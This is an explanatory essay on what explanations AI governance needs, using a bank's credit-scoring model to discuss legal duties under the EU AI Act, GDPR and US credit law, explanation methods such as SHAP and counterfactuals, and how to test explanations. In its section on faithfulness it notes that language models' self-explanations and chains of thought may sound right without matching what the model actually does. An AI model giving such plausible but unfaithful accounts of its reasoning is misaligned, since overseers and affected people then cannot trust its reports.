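# What explanations AI governance needs: predicting, controlling and detecting failures of AI systems

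## Explanations of AI systems and the four goals they can serve

An explanation of an AI system is information about why the system produces its outputs, given to someone who will use it for a purpose. Modern systems need explaining because developers choose the data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. A simple model has a handful of parameters, and a person can read from them the rule the model follows. A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions, and even its developers cannot read them that way. People usually call such a model a black box.

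Governments and companies have mostly responded by asking that AI be "explainable". *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability, though not all in the same sense. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no agreed definition among financial authorities. US bank regulators ask how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD asks whether the person affected can understand how the outcome came about. "Interpretability" has no settled meaning either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use it for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it gave a certain output, while the US standards body NIST uses the two words the other way round.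 "Explanation" in the broad sense covers both how a model works and why it gave a certain output.

### One credit score, five questions

A lender's credit score shows why a single explanation seldom serves everyone who asks for one. The score estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies how a regulator might oversee a credit-scoring model, using one built as a lender would build it. The model uses boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, and was trained on more than 500 features (facts about each borrower) for over 200,000 borrowers. Suppose a bank uses a model like this.

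The bank's validator, who checks the model before anyone relies on it, wants to know how it will score applicants in a recession. The training records may not include one, so past accuracy is not enough to predict this. An engineer has noticed that the model marks people down for something irrelevant, such as a quirk in how one branch enters addresses, and wants to know what to change to remove this rule without affecting the rest. An auditor, who examines the model on behalf of others, wants to find where it fails, including where it gets borrowers right for a bad reason. The financial regulator wants to know whether the score reflects the borrowers or the lender's own interest, because a score that understates risk lets a lender borrow more against the same capital.

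Four goals of governance motivate these questions. Prediction means saying in advance what a system will do, especially on inputs nobody has tried. Control means changing its behaviour in an intended way without disturbing the rest. Failure detection means finding where it goes wrong, before or after release. Incentive alignment means aligning the choices of those who build or use a system with the interests of those who bear the consequences. An explanation helps with this when it exposes a choice that suits only the builder.

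People owe reasons to someone they have judged, such as a refused applicant, whether or not those reasons help anyone manage the model. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, separates two judgements that such reasons make possible. The affected person can judge whether the individual decision is acceptable, and so whether to contest it, and citizens collectively can judge whether the system's use is justified at all. One participant in the study thought the first judgement mattered partly because people who find a decision acceptable will not file a challenge merely to cause delay.

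The explanation "Your debts are too high for your income" may be what the applicant needs. But the validator can't use it to predict how the model will perform in a recession, and the regulator can't use it to determine the lender's motives. The engineer could collect many such explanations and still not find the faulty rule.

### Explaining the model and documenting the work

Some requests for explanation concern how people build and govern an AI system rather than how its model works. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt treats how the model functions, and how it came to a specific output, as questions of interpretability. How people designed, tested and now govern the system are questions of transparency, and the answers are documents about institutions and their decisions. Mittelstadt adds traceability, meaning the records an investigator will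 need later, such as the training data and logs of what the system did. Nobody can compute an explanation after the event without those records.

Documentation may well be the more useful of the two for deciding who should answer for a harm. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes this view in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, noting that bank auditors ask for the accounts, not a map of the employees' synapses. Bryson would make records of the human actions behind a system mandatory for commercial AI. For most commercial AI, Bryson also wants either ways to test how outputs change with inputs or logs of both. Bryson would let vendors decide how far to open up the internal workings, provided the law holds them accountable for what their systems do.

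The comparison works for questions about what people did. It works less well for the validator's question, because the bank's files describe a recession only if someone thought to test for one. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) draws the line in a similar place: documentation can alert practitioners to problems that might arise in deployment, but it does not necessarily let them understand the causes, and for single cases explanation methods can help. US bank regulators also keep the two apart. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), documentation belongs to governance, where it helps a bank track recommendations and exceptions. Interpretability measures come up under validation, as one practical way to assess a model's design where a review of the underlying theory is less practical. Internal audit generally does neither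 job and checks whether others did them rigorously. (The guidance leaves out generative AI, on the ground that it is changing too fast.)

### What each method takes in and gives out

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning that developers keep their form simple enough to read without a separate explanation. A decision tree, for example, reaches a score through a chain of if-then questions, and a generalised additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds these up. Concept bottleneck models apply a related idea to neural networks by forcing the computation through concepts that people have named beforehand.

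Most other methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to an opaque model after it has been trained. Feature attribution, the most familiar in finance, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output in a single case. SHAP treats the features as joining the prediction one at a time and credits each with the average change it makes across all possible orders. These credits add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score. LIME, the other well-known method, runs the model on slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple model to the results. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote from insurance supervisors, a driver might learn from feature attribution that driving history had a 40% influence on an insurance premium and the type of vehicle 30%.

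A counterfactual is an input changed in some respect to see how the output would change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's case that would have made the model produce the outcome they wanted. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. A self-explanation is a model's reply when someone asks why it gave an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, so their faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model actually does, is uncertain.

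Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal representations and computations that produce a model's behaviour. Researchers analyse the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes an input. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations they have labelled, for instance by whether the input sentence was true. The probe then predicts that property from new activations.

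A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in a large store of activations and rewrites each one, *h*, as a sum:

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

Each *φ* is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each *α* is the strength of that direction for a given input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers hope that each direction will represent one concept. Single neurons often do not, because one neuron may respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers also call these directions features, but they are unrelated to the features in a credit file, which are its columns. One form of steering changes what the model does by adding a direction to its activations while it runs.

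A circuit is a map of the components that together produce a behaviour and of the connections that carry information between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find one. Researchers can start with a set of inputs that all use the same ability, such as comparing numbers, and search for the smallest set of components that reproduces it. Or they can start with a single query and trace how internal features led to the answer. In both cases, they can test the map by switching components off or swapping their activity.

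Training-data attribution identifies the training examples that most influenced a given output. Some versions search for training text that matches the output, and others estimate how the output would change if an example had been given more or less weight in training. Barez and colleagues do not class it as mechanistic because it traces the output to the data without explaining the computation in between.

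In behavioural testing, the tester chooses inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs alone. This takes few resources and scales well, so it is the natural alternative to every method meant to explain AI systems.

Some methods give a local explanation, which covers one output, and others give a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. A counterfactual for one applicant is local. So is a set of SHAP scores, although an analyst can average SHAP scores over many applicants to rank the features for the whole model. According to Mittelstadt, full global understanding, where one person can follow every step to every possible output, is practical only for fairly simple models. With more complex models, people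 may still be able to understand a segment or a particular characteristic.

Inputs of the kind used to train or test a model are in-distribution, and inputs that differ in kind are out-of-distribution. If the bank trained its model during years of growth, applicants in the validator's recession who have just lost long-held jobs and spent their savings may be out-of-distribution, even though they fill in the same form as everybody else. An explanation that describes the model well on last year's applicants may not describe it as well on these.

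### What engineers, deployers and policymakers have wanted

People who work on AI in different roles want explanations to serve different goals. Jessica Newman compared three lists of these goals in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. The engineering list comes from a 2018 survey published by the engineers' association IEEE, and the deployment list from an overview of a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The governance list comes from the Royal Society's policy briefing *Explainable AI* (2019).

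| Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Check that results are not errors | Give the system's rationale | Give users confidence that the system works |
| Gain control by seeing flaws | Describe strengths and weaknesses | Guard against bias |
| Improve the system | Show how it will behave in future | Meet regulations and policy |
| Discover new knowledge | Help people and machines work together | Preserve people's agency in decisions |

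Three of the four goals are easy to find in the table. Control is in the engineering column, prediction is in the deployment column, and failure detection appears in some form in all three. The claim of the person judged also appears, as agency. Incentive alignment is missing, unless compliance with regulations counts. Nobody in the table seems to expect that the party supplying the explanation might have reasons to build the wrong model, which is the situation Blattner and colleagues start from.

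Brookings describes a 2020 study, covering 20 organisations and about 30 interviews, in which most deployments of explanation methods served the organisation's own engineers. They used local methods such as feature importance as a sanity check. Participants found global methods much harder to implement, and many organisations were unclear what they wanted explanations for. Other people also have a stake in explanations. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), they include managers who must justify outputs to customers and auditors who want evidence of compliance, and demands are likely to be much heavier in credit scoring than in targeted advertising. O'Shaughnessy thinks leaving explanations to developers creates an accountability problem, because developers then produce the information, judge it and decide what to do about it.

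O'Shaughnessy identifies five uses that policymakers have made of transparency and explanation, ranging from exact requirements to very loose ones. US credit law is at the exact end. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered or scored. Legislators hoped that applicants would learn how to improve their credit and that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, so the notice is meant both to help the person judged and to align incentives. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders that they must give reasons even when their models are complex. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, but the requirement is in the regulation itself.

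The second use is nonbinding guidance on how companies govern their own models. O'Shaughnessy's example was the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which new guidance replaced in April 2026. In this use, staff who challenge a model's design treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among several.

Third, there are rules for heavily regulated industries. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to explain to the state regulator how they use outside data about consumers. The required explanation is a general account of purpose and use, and the regulator was unlikely to have the resources to evaluate anything more technical. O'Shaughnessy expected explanation methods to be useful mainly within insurance companies, as they prepared for tests for unfair discrimination.

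Liability law is the fourth use. Its main example was the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a system and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

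A 2019 Idaho law covers pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether an accused person will reoffend or fail to appear in court. It opens all the documents, data and records behind such a tool to public inspection but does not require anyone to explain the tool. In Mittelstadt's terms, this is transparency rather than interpretability. The records were intended for defence lawyers, researchers and watchdog groups, who have to explain the tool themselves. O'Shaughnessy advises policymakers who do require an explanation to name its audience and objective, because what helps a developer improve a model is very different from what a consumer or an oversight body can use.

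## Turning a legal duty or policy goal into a requirement that can be tested

An auditor can check whether a bank has met a duty to explain only if someone has specified which goal the explanation serves, who receives it and what counts as success. Legislators usually name the recipient but often leave readers to infer the goal, and they rarely define success precisely enough for two people to reach the same verdict on the same explanation.

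### The European duties

The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except when the aim is to detect fraud. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Most of these requirements help the deployer predict how the system will behave. A bank that buys a scoring model should learn from the instructions when not to trust it, so a fair test would be to give bank staff the instructions and see whether they can identify the kinds of case the model handles badly.

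Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system. The overseer should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The main goal is to detect failures. A supervisor could test this by measuring how often overseers reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. Explanations do not always improve this rate, and the article does not set a required rate.

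Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

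The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles anyone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)). The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision disagreed and declined to enforce it, on the ground that the company had met its duty, although the company had told CK nothing more.

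A second Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. CK should also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the company told her. The court thought that nobody could verify the information with less disclosure than this. It also had reason to be suspicious, because the score the company had disclosed to CK suggested very good credit.

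The CJEU instead required the company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The company could meet the requirement with a counterfactual explanation, telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

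This settles what the explanation is for and who it is for, and "understand and challenge" is close to something a tester could measure. But the expert's list would also have let CK check whether the explanation was true. A short, readable account usually doesn't allow that, so someone with access to the model has to check it for her. The procedure for trade secrets provides such a person only when the company claims secrecy.

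The GDPR right also depends on how much the lender relies on the score. Under an earlier CJEU ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have to use Article 86 instead.

### The American and Canadian duties

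The official commentary on Regulation B clarifies the US lender's duty to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't simply report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" may be enough, even if the applicant can't tell from it what to change.

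The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The two comparisons can rank the factors differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant earns 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for existing debt. If people at or just above the cut-off average 25 and 40, the applicant falls short by 15 points on credit history and 20 on debt. If all applicants average 40 and 45, the shortfalls are 30 and 25, so credit history now ranks first. The lender could lawfully put either reason first. A boosted-tree model assigns no points to single factors, so a lender might use SHAP instead, but SHAP also measures each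 factor against an average, and the lender still has to choose which group to average over.

US bank supervisors ask for much less. Their guidance of 17 April 2026, the successor to SR 11-7 from 2011, leaves interpretability measures optional. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

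The most useful idea in the guidance for judging an explanation is probably "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. A supervisor could ask whether an explanation helped anyone challenge a model in this way, and what the bank changed as a result.

One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), used to give more specific guidance. In its examiners' handbook on model risk, it asked banks to determine whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use, at least where the model's design was hard to evaluate. The OCC rescinded that handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance. It also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

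The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which applies mainly to these systems. The title is the US government's new term for AI in general. The OCC suggests classifying a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the agency it is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability among the factors in that classification, along with others such as reversibility and autonomy. The framework creates no new requirements for banks,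 so if a US bank used a language model to refuse loans, the binding duty to explain would come from consumer credit law.

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, expects banks and insurers to set their own explainability requirements under *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. These requirements may vary with a model's purpose and autonomy, applicable regulations and the possible effects on customers. Whoever proposes an AI model should consider, when making the case for using it, how much explainability it needs and whether a black box needs other controls. According to its covering letter, OSFI added material on explainability throughout the guideline after institutions asked for more.

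It is sensible to set the standard before anyone builds the model, because this makes it harder to lower the standard later to fit the result. But a bank has an interest in setting a low standard to begin with. OSFI's main protection against this is an independent review of each model, with more scrutiny for riskier models.

None of these texts contains a number that an explanation must reach:

| Duty | Main goal | Recipient | What counts as success |
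|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Prediction | Deployer | The deployer can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Failure detection | Overseer | The overseer can notice anomalies and override the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons for the person judged | Affected person | The explanation is "clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Reasons for the person judged | Affected person | The person can understand and challenge the decision |
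| US Regulation B | Reasons for the person judged; incentive alignment | Refused applicant | The reasons are specific and come from factors the lender used |
| US model-risk guidance | Prediction; failure detection | Bank's validators | Undefined, and the guidance is not enforceable |
| Canada's E-23 | Varies with the model | Varies with the model | The institution decides |

### Explainability in proportion to risk

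A supervisor who read the older model-risk rules strictly could keep complex models out of banking. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US as they stood before the recent changes. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but most implied it, for example by requiring boards to understand the models well enough to challenge them and validators to confirm that the design was sound. If meeting these requirements means tracing how a model reached each outcome, a deep neural network fails, because nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs.

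The rules also have the side effect of requiring the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because complex models in important uses get high risk ratings and therefore closer scrutiny. The problem is worse when firms buy their models from third parties. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Under the Emirati standards, a bank must treat a third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, whereas the Japanese authority accepts validation based on the best information available.

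Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that firms set a standard of explainability for each use, with a higher standard where the firm must justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where errors are expensive. A developer who wanted a complex model would have to show how much it improved on simpler ones across varied scenarios, including some with very different inputs. International insurance supervisors have suggested a more cautious option, in which an insurer keeps a traditional model for its decisions and uses the complex one only to challenge and refine it.

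The paper's most consequential proposal is a waiver that would let a firm use a model that fell short of the standard, provided the shortfall was limited and the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some by outsiders), continuous monitoring of outputs, closer human oversight and "circuit breakers" that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appeared.

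Models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements would face tighter limits. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain types of exposure, or impose a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's model can reduce its required capital. The floor works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits how much the bank can gain from a score that understates risk.

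Proportionality seems right as a principle, but the waiver requires a supervisor to find that a model falls only slightly short, and nobody can yet measure that. The same paper reports that there are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. Human oversight is also a doubtful substitute for explanation if the overseer can't tell when the model is wrong. The comparison with simpler models is the most solid part of the proposal because it can be done now. It may sometimes remove the problem, since OSFI and Canada's Global Risk Institute have pointed out that complex models do not always predict better.

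### Whether an explanation is needed at all

If good enough performance can excuse a missing explanation, regulators could perhaps ask for performance alone. The philosopher Alex John London argues for something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled explanation of why it works. Medical theories about how treatments work have often been wrong, and some treatments that should have helped in theory were useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should require careful evidence of a system's accuracy and reliability for a specific use, and should discourage other uses.

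In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen also object to the explanations themselves. A law promises people the reasons for a decision, but the usual post hoc method takes its reasons from a second, simpler model fitted to the outputs of the model that made the decision. These may not be the reasons behind the decision, so people can't safely use them to plan what to do next or to decide whether anyone deserves blame. Babic and Cohen would prefer an open choice between a model that is interpretable by design, which may be less accurate, and an opaque one. In an earlier article on medical AI, written with Sara Gerke and Theodoros Evgeniou, they urged regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness and to put more products through clinical trials.

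Their objection applies well to LIME, which fits a second model, but less well to a counterfactual that the lender found by running the credit model again. That counterfactual is a fact about the credit model itself, which would have approved this applicant with this change, although it doesn't show how the model arrived at either answer.

The main reply to both arguments is that tests cover only the conditions tested. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives an example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to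 intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use it on patients.

More testing on the same records would have reinforced the mistake. London could fairly answer that the researchers had tested how well the network predicted deaths under the usual care, but were considering using it to decide who needed that care. A trial of that second use would have exposed the problem, though some patients with asthma might have died in it. The researchers found the problem without such a trial because they could read the rule.

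So the disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can test a system under the conditions of its real use before it does harm. A lender can do this for a model that decides which customers receive a marketing letter. Mistakes do little harm, the results arrive within weeks, and an explanation would probably add little. But nobody can stage a recession to test a model that approves loans, and by the time the lender sees how borrowers repay, it has already made the loans. An explanation could be valuable here if it lets the validator see that the model relies on a pattern that a recession would break, though whether it does so also needs to be tested.

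Performance tests are even less useful to the person being assessed. A credit model can be highly accurate on average and still reject an applicant because a clerk recorded a repaid loan as outstanding. That applicant needs to know that the loan counted against them.

### From a broad goal to a pass mark

Requirements often fail because their goals are too far removed from anything measurable. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) offers a way to work back from such a goal to the qualities it depends on. The paper treats the qualities people want from explanations ("desiderata") as dependent on one another. Accountability, for example, depends on faithfulness, because holding a lender to its stated reasons achieves nothing if those reasons did not drive the decision. The framework represents these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from one quality to another when the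 first must be in place before it makes sense to pursue the second.

To build the graph, experts begin with the broad goal and ask whether each quality belongs to the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Fairness belongs mainly to the system, so a lender can't fix a biased model by explaining it better. The experts then check whether each quality has a clear definition, a formal expression, a working algorithm and a way to measure success.

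A quality that passes all four checks can go into a requirement. Others may first need a new mechanism, such as a better interface. Some broad goals can't be met until the qualities they depend on are in place, and explanation methods alone can't achieve those goals.

The paper applies this to human oversight and to compulsory audits. For oversight, it finds usable tests of faithfulness and of whether explanations hold up when conditions change. Understandability and effectiveness, which are much closer to what overseers need, still lack precise definitions. In audits, developers can already measure most of the properties that matter, such as a system's robustness, without explanations. Except for fairness, there has been little research on how explanations could help certify those properties. The graphs rest on the judgement of the researchers who drew them, so other experts might draw them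 differently, and no large-scale empirical study has tested them. They still help find the point in a chain where measurement becomes possible.

Regulators and others who write a requirement should start with the decision the explanation is meant to improve, such as whether to approve the model, override one of its outputs or contest a refusal, rather than with a general goal like "understanding the model". If no explanation could change what anyone does, they can drop the requirement, unless someone is owed an explanation as a matter of respect or law.

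The requirement should next describe the user in enough detail that a tester could recruit similar people. The test should compare users' decisions with and without the explanation, on cases where the tester knows the right answer. In both conditions, users should have everything else they would normally have, including the results of ordinary performance tests. Otherwise the tester may credit the explanation for information that users would have had anyway. A separate check should establish that the explanation is faithful to the model, because a persuasive but false explanation can also change decisions.

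Someone other than the developer should set the pass mark before the results are known. The pass mark should reflect how much harm a wrong decision does. The requirement also has to state what happens if the explanation fails the test. Otherwise, the developer can report the failure and carry on as before.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank's policy reads "The credit model must be explainable", and the bank has to comply with the GDPR. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

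The CJEU's standard implies that the notice should help a refused applicant decide whether to contest the refusal because something in their file is wrong. Most refused applicants have no training in statistics. They can challenge the decision only after understanding the notice, and understanding it helps only if it names factors that affected the score. The bank therefore needs to test first whether the named factors affected the model's score, and then whether people understand the notice.

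For the first test, each notice lists up to four factors and one change that would have led to approval. The bank's validators take 1,000 recent refusals, make the stated change in each file and run the model again. They must also update any values that depend on the change, such as the ratio of debt to income when the change is a higher income. The notices pass if the model now approves at least 980 of the 1,000 applicants.

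The second test uses 400 volunteers, who each receive a description of an imaginary person's finances and a refusal from the bank. In half of the cases, an error in the bank's file caused the refusal, such as a repaid loan recorded as outstanding, and in the rest the file is accurate. At random, 200 volunteers get the new notice and 200 get the bank's old one, which gives a low score as the only reason. All of them may look at the file. A volunteer answers correctly by contesting the refusal and identifying the error if there is one, or by accepting the refusal if there isn't. The test counts both kinds of case because otherwise a notice that encouraged everyone to complain would look like a success.

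The bank compares the share of correct decisions with the new notice, *p*₁, and with the old one, *p*₂. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is approximately:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/200 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/200]

The supervisor sets the pass mark at 10 percentage points and requires the whole interval to lie above it. If 75% of volunteers decide correctly with the new notice and 55% with the old one, the improvement is 20 points and the interval runs from about 11 to 29, so the notice passes. If only 70% decide correctly with the new notice, the improvement is 15 points, but the interval runs from about 6 to 24, so the notice fails. The bank can then improve the notice, or repeat the test with more volunteers if it believes the true effect is large enough.

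The choice of 10 points is a policy judgement, which the supervisor can make by weighing the expected benefit against the cost of better notices. If the bank refuses 20,000 people a year and 2% of those refusals result from an error in the file, 400 people have good grounds to complain. A 10-point improvement among them would mean about 40 more people contesting a wrongful refusal each year.

The policy could now read:

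> Every refusal notice must name no more than four factors that affected the score, and one change that would have led to approval. Validators must make that change for a sample of 1,000 refused applicants and run the model again, and it must approve at least 98% of them. In a randomised test with members of the public, the notice must increase the rate of correct decisions about whether to contest a refusal by at least 10 percentage points, compared with a notice that reports only a low score, with 95% confidence. The bank must repeat the first test whenever it retrains the model, and both tests whenever it changes the notice. If the notice fails either test, a loan officer must review every refusal until it passes.

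Volunteers reading about an imaginary person may take more or less care than a real applicant who has just been refused a loan, so the bank should also record how many real applicants contest their refusals and how many of those challenges succeed. If volunteers find the errors but real applicants almost never do, the bank should review how the notice reaches people and how hard it is to complain.

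## Checking that an explanation matches the model

The bank in the worked example reran its model before testing its notices on the public, because people can understand a notice even when it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. "High debt" is a plausible reason for refusing almost any loan, so an applicant will probably believe it whether or not debt affected the score.

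Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works just by reading it carefully. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reasons doesn't help either, because the model may have reached the same answer for different reasons. The problem is acute when language models explain their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

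An explanation that helps users make better decisions may still not be faithful to the model's reasoning, so better decisions are weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

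*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of language models' written explanations, though in a small sample. An auditor couldn't use such a correlation to determine whether a particular explanation is faithful.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. One hospital model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. An explanation that stated this rule was faithful to the model, but the rule was terrible medical advice. An auditor looking for faults wants this kind of explanation, but a doctor shouldn't read it as a fact about patients.

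### Two rules with the same explanation

An explanation can be correct by its own definition and still fail to answer someone's question. Suppose one lender approves applicants only if they have a steady job and a clean repayment record (an AND rule), while another approves them if they have either (an OR rule). In the table, 1 means yes or approved, and 0 means no or refused.

| Steady job | Clean record | AND lender | OR lender |
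|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both is approved by both lenders and asks how much each fact mattered. SHAP answers with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

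The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have a baseline value, here 0. In practice, SHAP usually averages over other people's values instead of using a single baseline. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

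With two inputs, *S* is either empty or contains only the other input, and both cases have a weight of ½. For the steady job, the arithmetic is:

AND: *φ* = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

OR: *φ* = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The clean record also gets ½ under both rules, by symmetry. In each case the two values add up to 1, as they should. The two lenders could therefore give this applicant identical explanations. But if the applicant loses the job, the AND lender refuses and the OR lender still approves.

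The Shapley values don't show this difference because they average over the orders in which the inputs can be added. The input added second gets all the credit under the AND rule, and the input added first gets it under the OR rule. The applicant only wants to know what would happen if one fact changed now, and the lender can find out by changing that fact and running the model again.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

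The problem is much more general than this example. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

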